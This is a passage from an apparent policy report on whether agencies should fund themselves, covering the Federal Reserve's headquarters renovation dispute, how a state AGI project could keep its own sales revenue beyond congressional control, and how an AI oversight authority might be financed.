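| 20 | 163.5 | 219.1 | 75% |

The agency hits the cap in the fifth year. After twenty years it can afford only three quarters of its original work, although nobody voted for a cut. It then needs a new law to raise the cap, and either chamber can block that law. At that point standing funding protects the agency little better than an annual appropriation would.

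Dodd-Frank reduced this problem for the CFPB by tying its cap to the pay and benefits of state and local government workers instead of consumer prices. That covers the rising cost of staff, but not the cost of handling more complaints or supervising more lenders. Kruly notes that the act also let the bureau seek another $200 million if its director told the president and Congress that the Fed's money would not be enough. However, Congress had to appropriate the extra money, so the bureau would have had to go through the process that its funding was meant to avoid.

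A cap can also be a share of another figure, such as the regulated industry's revenue. The agency's limit then rises with the industry but falls in a slump, when companies may need closer supervision. The choice of base year can matter as much as the percentage. If the CFPB's cap were 6.5 per cent of the Fed's current operating expenses, it would be almost $690 million a year at the early 2026 rate of spending, compared with about $398 million under the 2009 base at 2022 levels. But the cap would then depend on how much the Fed chose to spend on its own operations.

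### The Fed's headquarters renovation

The Fed approved the renovation of two neighbouring buildings in Washington in 2017, and work began in 2022. According to Hindustan Times' *US attorney general says won't reopen criminal case against former Fed chair*, the estimate for the whole project rose from $1.3 billion in early 2020 to $2.4 billion by the end of 2024. Construction alone went from $921 million to $2.018 billion. The board's approved budget is now $2.46 billion.

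No legislature voted on these sums. Capital Brief reports that the Fed defended the project by citing its legal authority "to determine all of its expenses and obligations". In *Glass Houses, Glass Atriums*, the blog FinRegRag points out that the public learned many of the details only because the buildings stand on Constitution Avenue, where the Fed needs approval from a federal planning commission.

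The Fed's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published a 121-page review on 30 September 2026. He found no crime or administrative misconduct, but he faulted how the Fed had managed its main contract. Government builders often agree a guaranteed maximum price with a contractor. GSA OIG, the inspector general's office of the agency that manages most federal buildings, describes this price as the sum of the estimated cost of the work, a fixed fee and a reserve for surprises. If the work costs more than that, the contractor normally has to pay the difference.

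The Fed had still not agreed such a price by July 2026, four years after construction began. It obtained a cost estimate from its construction manager only in January 2026, after awarding more than $2 billion of work, according to passages quoted in Anews' *Trump demands Powell resign from Federal Reserve board over headquarters renovation* (2026). The Fed was therefore paying costs as they arose and carrying most of the risk.

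Fed officials mainly blamed inflation. Horowitz agreed that it had contributed but found that costs had risen faster than prices. He asked the board for an analysis of how much inflation had added, but it didn't provide one. Instead, two of its senior economists argued that any general index of construction costs can mislead when applied to a single project. Their argument was reasonable, and it is also a reason not to rely on a general index to cap an agency's spending. But it did not explain why the Fed had failed to get an estimate from its own contractor.

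Horowitz found that marble, private elevators and roof gardens, which had attracted most of the political criticism, added little to the overrun. Some of the marble was included because Trump's appointees to a planning commission had asked for it, according to Scripps News' *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement*. The Fed's switch in 2023 from open workspaces to mostly closed offices, which delayed the design and the search for a maximum price, cost more.

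The Fed's inspector general had warned it about how it managed building renovations. Federal Reserve OIG's *Opportunities Exist for the Board to Improve Recordkeeping, Cost Estimation* (2014) examined the renovation of another Fed building and called for better cost estimates and controls. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Improve the Management of Its Renovation Projects* (2021) found that the Fed had hired architects for the headquarters before setting up a proper system for governing the project. In 2022, however, the inspector general's office judged the process for changing renovation contracts generally effective. Mint's *'Jerome should be forced to resign'* reports that, according to the 2026 review, the board had failed to act on problems from the earlier project. An inspector general can recommend a change but cannot withhold money until the agency makes it.

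### The campaign against Powell

Trump had long wanted the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, to cut interest rates quickly. In July 2025 Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, wrote to Powell to complain about the renovation's supposed luxuries. Bill Pulte, who leads the federal housing finance regulator, urged Congress to investigate Powell's testimony about the project but offered no evidence that Powell had deceived anyone. Powell asked the inspector general for a review that month.

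In January 2026 Powell revealed that the Justice Department had sent the Fed grand jury subpoenas and threatened to indict him over his testimony to a Senate committee. He called the renovation a pretext. CBS News' *Fed watchdog finds no laws broken in $2.5 billion Fed renovations* reports that a federal judge agreed and cancelled the subpoenas, finding that prosecutors were trying to pressure Powell to vote for lower rates or resign. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, refused to vote for any new chairman until the inquiry ended. Prosecutors dropped it in April, which cleared the way for Kevin Warsh's confirmation.

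When the inspector general's report appeared in September, Trump demanded that Powell resign from the Fed's board and suggested suing him for "either corruption or incompetence". Two days later Attorney General Todd Blanche said he would not reopen the criminal case. Brown (2026) reported in *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell* that Blanche thought Powell had overseen the project badly but said such mistakes were not necessarily a crime.

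The inquiry also kept Powell on the Fed's board. His term as chairman ended in May, but he stayed on as a governor, which stopped Trump from filling his seat. He can remain until January 2028, and at first said he would not leave until the investigation was over. After the November elections, Trump was still one seat short of a majority on the board, and the new Democratic Senate will be able to block his nominees, according to Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed*.

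### Weak oversight and a political weapon

The renovation dispute shows both weak oversight of self-funded spending and the use of oversight to apply political pressure. The Fed managed the project badly, which gave Trump a plausible complaint to use in a dispute about interest rates. His motives don't invalidate the inspector general's findings on the contract, nor does the poor management invalidate the judge's finding about the subpoenas.

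An annual budget vote might have forced the Fed to produce a firm cost estimate earlier, but it would not have guaranteed a cheap building. According to Construction Dive, *The Wall Street Journal* found that owners often face overruns like the Fed's on complex projects. An annual vote would also have let legislators who wanted lower interest rates threaten the rest of the Fed's budget.

A cap on yearly operating costs would have done little to limit spending on the building. If the Fed spreads the $2.46 billion cost over fifty years in its accounts, the building adds about $49 million a year, less than half a per cent of the Fed's operating expenses. A separate limit on each large project would be more useful, especially if the agency had to explain any increase in public before signing more contracts. This would control building costs without giving politicians influence over interest rates.

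Warsh has ordered an independent audit of the Fed's headquarters renovation and promised to recover money for any work the Fed paid for but did not receive. He also brought in the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal buildings agency. *Fed's Warsh cracks down on HQ renovation, taps GSA to lead* (Revell, 2026) describes the agency as taking charge, while Scripps News describes its role as consulting. The GSA has far more building experience than the Fed, but it belongs to the executive branch, so the president's appointees will gain some influence over how the Fed spends its money.

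### Who pays and appoints the auditors

Powell appointed Horowitz in June 2025, weeks before asking him to review the renovation. FinRegRag argues that a truly independent inspector general would have caught the costly design choices early. Senators Rick Scott and Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2023 that the president choose the Fed's inspector general with the Senate's consent.

The office has still acted with some independence from the Fed's leaders. Besides criticising the renovation, it found that the information security programmes of both the Fed's board and the CFPB were no longer effective, according to American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs*. It has also criticised the administration, finding that stop-work orders had temporarily left the CFPB unable to carry out some of its legal duties, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed OIG report outlines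 Trump administration efforts to scale back CFPB* (2026).

Having the president appoint inspectors general carries its own risk. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them. If the president appointed the Fed's inspector general, Trump could have replaced Horowitz with someone willing to send prosecutors a criminal referral.

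GAO is more independent of the president, but Congress sets its budget each year. In 2025, while GAO was investigating the administration's withholding of funds, a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million. Congress rejected the cut, but GAO could hardly ignore the threat.

Even a self-funded agency can have an auditor whose budget needs a yearly vote. The FDIC sets its own operating budget, but Congress decides each year how much the agency's inspector general may spend from the bank insurance fund. Legislators who wanted less scrutiny of the agency could cut the inspector general's budget without changing the FDIC's.

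## Whether a state AGI project could live on its own revenue

A state-run AGI project could charge companies, foreign governments and other public agencies to use its systems. If those sales covered its costs, it could keep working without an appropriation. In the United States, though, it could spend the income only with Congress's permission. It would also probably need public money for years before it earned enough.

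### Why sales income goes to the Treasury

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act dates from 1849. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Custodians of money* (2022), requires a federal official who receives money for the government "from any source" to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deducting anything first. A project therefore could not pay its electricity bill from its sales and hand over the rest.

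Congress can make exceptions. GAO's *U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, Department of the Interior* (2022) found that the bureau, which runs federal dams, could keep advance payments from water users in California because federal law allowed it. An office that relocated Navajo and Hopi families had no such law, and it broke the act when it sold cattle and kept the proceeds.

Government lawyers have applied the rule strictly. In 1978 the Justice Department concluded that undercover FBI agents had to pay everything they received into the Treasury, even their winnings from a single hand in an illegal card game. Congress then changed the law to let the FBI use such money to pay for undercover work.

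An agency cannot easily avoid the act by asking customers to pay someone else. The Federal Aviation Administration once waived landing fees for airlines that contributed to a separate trust, which bought buses for an airport near Washington. In 1984 an appeals court held that the fees belonged to the Treasury and that the plan would have added $3 million to the agency's budget without Congress's approval. An AGI project that offered free access to companies that paid its chip suppliers would face the same objection.

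### How one statute could let the project keep its income

Congress often lets an agency put its receipts into a revolving fund and spend from it. According to Budget Counsel's *Revolving Fund*, the law that creates such a fund counts as a permanent appropriation with no fixed amount, and the Navy reportedly had a revolving fund as early as 1878.

Congress could write an equally simple law for an AGI project, such as "the project may keep its sales income and spend it on developing artificial intelligence". That sentence specifies a source and a purpose, which is all the 2024 definition of an appropriation requires, although the Court has not ruled on a fund without a cap.

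In the Supreme Court case *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), the losing lenders warned that Congress could use the Bureau's funding method to free every civilian agency from financial control. The majority replied that the Appropriations Clause is only one part of Congress's power over money. Congress can still refuse to pass a law that funds an agency this way, or repeal it later. But the Appropriations Clause probably would not stop a Congress that wanted to give an AGI project its own permanent income.

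Congress would probably make that decision when the project was new and had few sales, so letting it keep the income would seem to give up very little money. If the income later grew to tens of billions of dollars, Congress would need a new law to take control of it, and the president could veto the bill. Legislators could avoid this by giving the permission an expiry date or by appropriating the sales income each year, as they do with patent fees.

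A Congress that received part of an AGI project's profits would also have a financial reason not to restrict it. *Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government* (Greve, 2016) found that regulatory agencies relied on money from outside appropriations to an unprecedented extent, and that some had become profit centres for Congress as well as for the executive. By the article's own account, this evidence is sketchy because reliable data are scarce.

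The government could instead own shares in an AI company. In August 2025, it agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded Intel but not yet paid. A company's sales income belongs to the company, so Congress doesn't appropriate it. But dividends, or the proceeds of selling the shares, would go to the Treasury under the general rule. An agency also normally needs specific legal authority to set up a company to do its work. The federal centre that tests AI models has no comparable income.

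### Whether the two-year limit on army money would apply

The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and that limit might cover a military AGI project. If it did, Congress would have to renew even a law letting the project spend its own sales revenue at least every two years.

The government could probably avoid the limit by choosing who runs the project. The Department of Energy, a civilian department that already builds the country's nuclear warheads, could run it. So could the Navy, because the Constitution provides for a navy in a separate clause with no time limit.

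Even an army project might escape most of the restriction. In 1904 the attorney general concluded that the limit covered only the support of an army in the strict sense, not the means an army uses in its operations. A later attorney general relied on that opinion in 1948 in finding no legal objection to Air Force aircraft funding that would remain available until spent. If AI systems count as equipment, Congress could fund an army's data centres permanently and have to renew only the soldiers' pay and upkeep.

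That reading is harder to defend if AI systems replace soldiers. An army of people needs constant pay and food, so the two-year limit makes Congress vote on its funding regularly. An automated force would mostly need chips, electricity and repairs. If all of these counted as equipment, the limit would restrict almost nothing the force needed. A court could therefore decide that the limit covers AI systems that do soldiers' work, but the 2024 ruling did not address the question.

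### Money and services from outside the government

If a president could not get a suitable law from Congress, he might look for money elsewhere. One theory of the separation of powers judges outside funding by whether the president could do the work alone. He may accept outside help with vetoes and pardons, because he can issue them without any staff and Congress cannot stop him by refusing money. But he can enforce laws, fight wars and give foreign aid only with means that Congress provides, so the theory calls these powers "resource-dependent".

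The theory holds that when work depends on resources, Congress may restrict outside money as well as the money it appropriates. Once the president controls the money, the legal limits on public funds apply, no matter who gave it. Otherwise he could get around any spending limit by keeping funds outside the Treasury. Building AGI clearly depends on resources because it requires data centres and a large staff.

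Some lawyers disagree, arguing that a president may spend the minimum necessary to carry out his constitutional duties even if Congress provides nothing. A president who considered AGI essential to national defence could try to use this argument, but early practice counts against it. In 1790 Alexander Hamilton thought the government plainly needed to offer rewards for catching counterfeiters, but he asked Congress for the money instead of taking it from another account.

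The Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s tested the same principle. Congress had barred the government from using its funds to support the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. White House officials secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly to secure the release of American hostages, and gave the proceeds to the Contras. They also raised money from private donors and foreign governments. Much of the money went through a nominally private organisation that the officials controlled.

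The officials believed the ban covered only money Congress had appropriated. A joint committee of Congress rejected this, warning that a president could otherwise raise money abroad for armies and weapons that Congress had refused to fund. However, courts overturned the convictions of two central figures because testimony they had given under immunity had tainted the evidence. The affair supports the legal principle, but it shows that officials can run a secretly funded programme before Congress finds out.

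Presidents have also considered private money for the army. In 1877 Congress adjourned without funding the army beyond June, and President Hayes asked whether private contributions could support it. His attorney general advised against them because the government would feel morally bound to repay the donors. During a shutdown in October 2025, President Trump said that a private donor had given $130 million for military pay, and his administration apparently accepted it. A single donor could do much more for an AGI project, since a large technology company might be able to supply a substantial share of the project's computing.

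It is harder to say whether foreign investment counts as public money. After Trump threatened tariffs, Japan pledged $550 billion for investments in the United States that he would help direct. If Japan paid a private company to build a data centre, no federal official would handle the money. But Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1980 that the government has in effect received money if an agency could have taken it and still decides how to use it. The more control a president had over the investment, the stronger Congress's case for treating it as public money.

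Free services leave a larger gap. A federal law forbids agencies to accept "voluntary services", but government lawyers interpret this as banning only work for which someone may later expect payment. An AI company could therefore lend engineers to the project or provide access to its models, if it waived payment and no other law prohibited the arrangement. Some law firms have done free work for the Commerce Department after the administration threatened them. Such help may be given in exchange for better treatment, which makes its legality doubtful.

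### The account for Venezuela's oil money

The administration has gone furthest with Venezuela's oil revenue. After US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Trump announced that money from the country's oil "will be controlled by me", the Cato Institute reported. Under his more cautious executive order, the money remains Venezuela's property while the United States holds it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Safeguards Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (2026).

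This arrangement was meant to protect the oil money from Venezuela's creditors, who were owed more than $150 billion and could have tried to seize it through the courts. Anderson and Zerden (2026), in *Unpacking the Trump Administration’s Plans for Venezuela’s Oil Revenue*, compare the order with the protection that President George W. Bush gave to Iraq's oil revenue after the 2003 invasion. But Iraq's central bank held those accounts, and independent monitors checked them. The US Treasury holds Venezuela's, and Anderson and Zerden question whether any statute allows this.

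Lee and Goodman's *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (2026) reports that the account had received $12.26 billion by the end of September 2026 and had $168.6 million left. Most of the rest went to currency auctions run by Venezuelan authorities. Cyprus Mail's *US handled $12 billion of Venezuela’s oil revenues, report says* (2026) adds that $133 million went directly to suppliers of Venezuela's government and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio decides how the money may be used.

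Super (2026) argues in *The Power of the Purse I* that the Miscellaneous Receipts Act covers this money, as well as the private donations for Trump's White House ballroom. Matt Glassman, a specialist in congressional procedure, told NOTUS he thought the administration would probably break the law if it spent the oil money on its own interests, but would have fewer problems if the revenue stayed in Venezuela's treasury.

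Because the United States returned almost 99 per cent of the money, the account looks more like supervision of another country's budget than a new source of income for the president. It is hard to be sure, however, because KPMG, the accounting firm that prepared the figures, did not formally audit them and the final recipients are unclear, according to Infobae's *EE. UU. captó 12 millardos de dólares de ingresos petroleros de Venezuela* (2026). Vigil's *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry* reports that in April a State Department witness could not tell Congress how much money was left.

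An AGI project could use a similar account. Foreign governments might deposit money for future AI services, and the president could decide when to release it to chip makers and builders. Officials could call the deposits foreign property even though the money would fund an American programme. Unlike the Venezuelan money, these deposits would buy something for the United States, so Congress would have a much stronger case for requiring an appropriation.

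### How China closed its army's businesses

In the 1980s China's leaders held down military spending and encouraged army units to earn money openly by running farms, hotels, transport companies and other businesses. The income helped pay for soldiers' living conditions, but the businesses also drew officers into smuggling and corruption and distracted units from training.

In July 1998 President Jiang Zemin ordered the armed forces to give up their companies, and the government increased their budget to replace some of the lost income. The army did not leave commerce completely, and Xi Jinping later ordered it to stop selling other services to the public.

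Jiang could close the businesses partly because the Communist Party still controlled officers' careers and the army still needed the state budget. Control over appointments can therefore help a government take back an armed body's income. But Jiang was the ruler and gave the order himself, and China had no independent legislature that could have acted against his wishes. A president who benefited from an AGI project's money would have little reason to give a similar order.

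### What Congress could achieve by withholding money

Suppose an AGI project costs $50 billion a year and Congress refuses to appropriate anything for it. The table shows how much of its spending the project would have to cut at different levels of sales.

| Annual sales ($ billion) | Cut if the project may keep its sales income | Cut if Congress must appropriate that income every year |
|---|---|---|
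| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 80 | 0% | 100% |

The two columns differ only in whether the law lets the project keep its receipts. A project that kept its $80 billion in sales could continue even if Congress refused to fund it, and could save $30 billion a year. After five years, it could run for another three without any sales, unless a distribution rule sent the surplus to the treasury. If Congress controlled the receipts, its refusal would force the project to stop.

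Sales to other government agencies would give Congress indirect power over the project's income. If a self-supporting project had $50 billion in sales, $30 billion of it to the military, Congress could cut the project's income by 60 per cent by forbidding the military to buy from it. Even a self-supporting AGI project would therefore be less independent if it sold mainly to the government.

The example also assumes that costs stay the same. AI developers have to pay for chips, buildings and training before a new system earns anything, and each new system may cost much more than the last. Suppose each system earns twice its own cost in the following year, and costs three times as much as the one before it until costs stop rising in the fifth year.

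| Year | Cost of the new system ($ billion) | Income from the previous system ($ billion) | Shortfall or surplus ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 shortfall |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 shortfall |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 30 shortfall |
| 4 | 270 | 180 | 90 shortfall |
| 5 | 270 | 540 | 270 surplus |

Each system makes a profit, but the project needs outside money for four years. From the second year to the fourth, Congress could withhold a third of what the project needed for its next system. Congress would lose that power in the fifth year, when the project's surplus would be almost twice the $140 billion that Congress had contributed. Legislators who waited for the project to become profitable before setting conditions would therefore have very little time to act.

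Private AI companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Their sales have grown quickly, but they still raise money from investors to build larger systems. A state project might also borrow or ask customers to pay in advance, if the law allowed it. Congress would then lose its control over the project's funding earlier, because lenders expecting large future sales could cover the shortfall.

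The real figures could be higher or lower. Competitors might force down prices, or the government might keep the best systems secret and sell only weaker ones. But if a project built AGI well before anyone else, it could charge a great deal for it.

Payment in kind and the project's use of its own AI would make its independence harder to measure. A chip maker might supply $20 billion of equipment in return for access to the project's systems. The project could also use its AI to do work it had previously hired people to do. If that cut its annual costs from $50 billion to $30 billion, it would need only $30 billion in annual sales to support itself. The programme would look smaller in the budget even though it was doing as much work as before. Congress would have to track computing capacity and the work done by AI systems, as well as money.

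### Whether rulers who need no taxes still need consent

English kings had to call Parliament when they needed taxes. Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Citizens who pay little tax may have less reason to demand a say in government, and rulers can use oil money to buy support or pay for security forces. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic.

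*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the argument to AI. If AGI can do most work, governments and companies will depend less on people and have less reason to invest in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and that AI could remove this need without anyone seizing power.

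AI could weaken rulers' dependence on people more than oil has. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to staff offices, collect information and carry weapons, and those people can refuse to obey. A ruler with capable AI systems might need far fewer people.

The evidence from oil is disputed, however. Poor or badly governed countries may depend on oil because other industries have failed, so researchers who compare countries can mistake a cause for an effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies.

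Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. It pays the state's oil income into a public fund, and parliament decides how much to spend. This suggests that a country with strong institutions can control a large new income if it sets the rules early. Norway's example is less reassuring about AGI, because its government still depends on Norwegians to run the country, and a government with AGI might not depend on its citizens in this way.

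The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so sales of $80 billion would cover only slightly more than 1 per cent of its budget. The project could pay for itself long before it could free the government from relying on taxpayers. The rentier-state argument would apply to the whole country only if AI income became a large part of national revenue. But even a much smaller project could be dangerous if it gave the president surveillance systems or weapons that needed few people to operate them.

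### Ways to restrain a project that does not need money

Once a project could pay for itself, a legislature would have to restrict its work, its supplies or the people who run it in order to control it. Most of these restrictions would need a law, which a president who supported the project could veto or fail to enforce.

| Method | What the legislature could do | How the project or the president could resist |
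|---|---|---|
| Limits on the work | Forbid particular systems or uses | The project could work in secret |
| Control of sales | Require a licence for large or foreign customers | The president's appointees might grant every licence |
| Control of supplies | Limit the project's chips, electricity or building permits | The project could stockpile chips or build its own power plants |
| Appointments | Refuse to confirm the project's head | The president could rely on acting heads, as he did at the CFPB |
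| Inspection | Give auditors access to accounts, staff and computing records | Officials could classify the records or delay access |
| Criminal penalties | Punish officials who ignore the limits | Prosecutors might not bring charges, and the president could pardon offenders |

Limits on chips and electricity would be the closest replacement for control over money, because a project with plenty of cash still could not train a large system without them. Inspectors can also check a data centre's power use more easily than the purpose of a payment. These limits would become less effective if new methods let the project build powerful systems with much less computing.

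Congress could also make the project's legal authorisation expire every two years, no matter how much the project earned. Either chamber could then stop the project by refusing to renew the authorisation, as with an annual appropriation. Congress already sets expiry dates for some surveillance powers. The law would have to order the project to shut down its systems when the authorisation expired, because a project that still had money might otherwise keep running.

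## Whether an AI oversight body should have its own funding

An AI oversight authority has nothing to sell, so it can become financially independent only if a law guarantees it a source of money, such as a levy on AI companies. Supporters of such a law fear that politicians and companies would otherwise deprive the authority of money. If the authority did not have to ask for its funding, opponents fear, nobody could correct it.

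### How governments pay for AI oversight now

The main public bodies that examine advanced AI depend on ordinary government budgets. The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so its money comes from that agency's annual appropriation. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science department, whose budget Parliament approves every year. *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, an early UK government announcement, put the state's investment in the institute at £100 million. Ministers could cut the institute's funding without changing any law.

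The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. National governments and the European Parliament agree the EU budget each year, within limits they set for about seven years at a time. Those limits make a sudden cut less likely, but the office still competes with the rest of the Commission for staff and money.

Campaigners and researchers have proposed stronger AI oversight bodies, but none of their proposals would in itself secure a body's funding. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the United States to set up a permanent AI regulator outside the Commerce Department and Britain to turn its institute into an independent regulator under the science department. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also calls for a British regulator of the most advanced AI development. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the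 UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* would make the existing institute independent of ministers but give it no regulatory powers. A permanent US statute would give an agency the legal authority to exist, but Congress would still have to fund it.

*Certified Safe* (2024) suggests charging AI developers fees like those the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies. The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, but the agency oversees about 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities, so an AI regulator would need far less.

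Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, propose taxing the AI industry to provide a steady source of money for oversight. They argue that governments already know how to collect taxes, and that much of the expertise needed for oversight lacks funding. They note that the US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority, though a later majority could repeal the tax just as easily. Congress used this procedure in 2025 to lower the cap on the consumer bureau's funding.

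Several American laws and bills rely instead on private evaluators. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to have an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department assess them every six months. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that developers usually decide who examines their systems and often pay for the work. They propose a separate fund, financed by AI companies, to pay qualified evaluators. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for the board that oversees auditors of listed companies.

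### The case for assured funding

The argument for protecting an AI overseer's money has three premises:

1. Whoever can cut a body's budget every year can influence its decisions.
2. The executive and AI companies have reasons to weaken an overseer, and they can reach the people who vote on its money.
3. An assured source of money removes that threat.

The 2012 *Harvard Law Review* note *Independence, Congressional Weakness, and the Importance of Appointment* gives evidence that budgets influence agencies' decisions. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission began with unusually broad powers in the 1970s, but budget cuts of 60 per cent between 1975 and 1990 left it, in one scholar's words, "if not a do-nothing, a do-very-little agency". When Arthur Levitt's SEC proposed stricter rules to keep accounting firms independent of their clients, members of Congress wrote and telephoned to threaten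 budget cuts and riders, and Levitt retreated from his proposal.

The best objection is that budgets rise and fall for many reasons. Most legislators have no opinion on a particular inspection, and a yearly vote can also enlarge an agency. The note argues that even a small cut can change an agency's behaviour, because officials expect a larger one the next year. This is plausible but hard to test, since an agency that gives way early leaves no public dispute to study. Levitt's account is better evidence because he described both the threat and his retreat, although he also wanted the SEC to control its own money.

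A president who supports an agency cannot easily protect it from such threats. According to the note, presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills between 1948 and 1979, but never because a bill provided too little money.

In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow explains how companies gain this influence. They can afford to follow an agency's work closely and challenge its decisions in court. They also lobby and give money to the legislators who oversee it. Officials may hope to work for the industry later, and the agency often depends on companies for information about the industry. AI developers have a particularly large advantage in information because they control access to their models, data and records. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what outside evaluators can see and given them very little time.

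Companies can also put pressure on an overseer through the executive. Barkow cites a case in which White House staff offered to intervene over a workplace safety rule if the textile industry made a large contribution to the president's re-election campaign. If the state ran an AGI project, the executive would have its own reason to weaken the overseer, because an inspection could delay the government's systems.

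However, not all AI companies want weak oversight. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. A poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues found that 86 per cent of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if development slowed. Legislators therefore have some reason to protect an overseer.

A company can support oversight in general and still fight a finding that delays its next product. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already appeared over what the embedded evaluators may publish. Few voters are likely to notice a small cut to the model-testing budget, but the companies would notice at once. A government has good reason to prevent accidents with its own AI, but less reason to want an inspector who might reveal that it was using AI against its political opponents.

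Assured funding removes only the threat to an oversight body's budget. Barkow recommends independent funding as one protection against capture but warns that it can backfire. Two federal bank regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, and those institutions could choose their regulator. The two agencies competed for them by overriding state laws that protected consumers.

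Supporters can reply that this happened because banks could switch regulators, which a law could prevent AI developers from doing. They can also point to the Federal Reserve. The *Harvard Law Review* note cites research finding that the Fed's main interest rate moved only slightly with economic concerns that senators raised at hearings, and not at all with hearings in the House. But the note doubts that other agencies could copy the Fed. Both parties broadly agree on what a successful central bank does, and senators risk disrupting the economy if they leave the Fed without a chairman. The parties have no comparable agreement about how cautious an AI regulator should be.

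The note's argument that self-funding shifts power to the president relied on the assumption that he could not easily dismiss an agency's leaders. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the president can probably dismiss the heads of any new agency that writes and enforces AI rules. Assured funding would therefore protect a US AI overseer from Congress and from yearly budget pressure, but it could leave the president in control of both the AGI project and its inspectors.

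### The case for a yearly vote

The argument against self-financing is that a budget vote is the control legislators can use most easily and most often. According to the note, the budget comes up every year on a fixed timetable, while any other bill has to compete for time in Congress. A yearly vote also lets a legislature respond to mistakes that nobody foresaw when it wrote the law.

The main weakness of this argument is that inspections could stop because legislators disagreed about something unrelated. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the previous year's funding to continue until it passes a new budget. It could still cut the overseer's funding, but only by voting to do so.

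Opponents of assured funding also say that the other controls are too weak. After what one historian called the Fed's most intense battles with Congress, in the 1970s, Congress required only formal reports on the Fed's targets, and the Fed weakened that requirement by setting wide ranges and moving the targets. In the early 1980s Congress wanted easier credit, so the Fed allied itself with the president, who wanted it tighter. An AI overseer with its own money could likewise seek one branch's protection against the other.

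These controls have become stronger in one respect. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a new regulation without a Senate filibuster. Congress had done this only once when the note appeared in 2012, but in 2017 it cancelled many regulations, including the consumer bureau's rule on arbitration. But the president can veto a cancellation, and the act applies only to rules, so it would not help legislators who thought an overseer was inspecting too little or licensing dangerous systems.

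The most serious worry is the overseer's power. An authority that can stop the release of an advanced AI system could cost a company billions of dollars or delay useful medical research. If it served one developer, it could approve that company's systems and hold back its competitors'. It would also know a great deal about the weaknesses of systems the country depended on.

Supporters of an independent overseer reply that some of its mistakes would do more harm than others. A government can lift an unnecessary ban, but it may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous system. This is a strong argument for protecting a cautious overseer from pressure, but not for protecting a captured one, which may be too lenient with the developers it favours.

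An annual vote would not reliably reveal that problem, because a legislator reading a budget request would not see the test results. In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) replied to Barkow that better design may do little for an agency that is already captured, because Congress may take a very long time to reform it. He argued that curing capture takes good information and political will, and therefore proposed a body within the executive to investigate captured agencies. One version of his plan would require the executive to carry out that body's recommendations unless Congress formally objected.

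If the executive also ran an AGI project, an AI overseer's investigators would need to be outside the executive. Bagley's proposal shows that a legislature can arrange to correct an agency without threatening its whole budget every year. The strongest argument for assured funding is the need to keep inspectors at work through a political dispute, and the strongest argument against it is the need for somebody to check their work, but a law can provide for both.

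### What a levy on two companies would raise

If a government charged OpenAI and Anthropic 0.1 per cent of their yearly revenue, it would raise about $135 million, with about $70 million from OpenAI and $65 million from Anthropic. These estimates use unaudited run rates, which project a recent period's sales over a full year. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

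The authority would get roughly half its money from each company. The table shows what would happen if one stopped paying or the two merged.

| Event | Yield at 0.1% ($ million) | Rate needed to raise $135 million |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pay | 135 | 0.10% |
| Anthropic stops paying | 70 | 0.19% of OpenAI's revenue |
| OpenAI stops paying | 65 | 0.21% of Anthropic's revenue |
| The companies merge | 135 | 0.10% of the merged company's revenue |

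With a fixed rate, the authority loses about half its income when one of the two companies leaves the country or goes bankrupt. If the law fixes the total instead, the remaining company's bill roughly doubles. A merger does not change the total, but the authority then depends on one payer.

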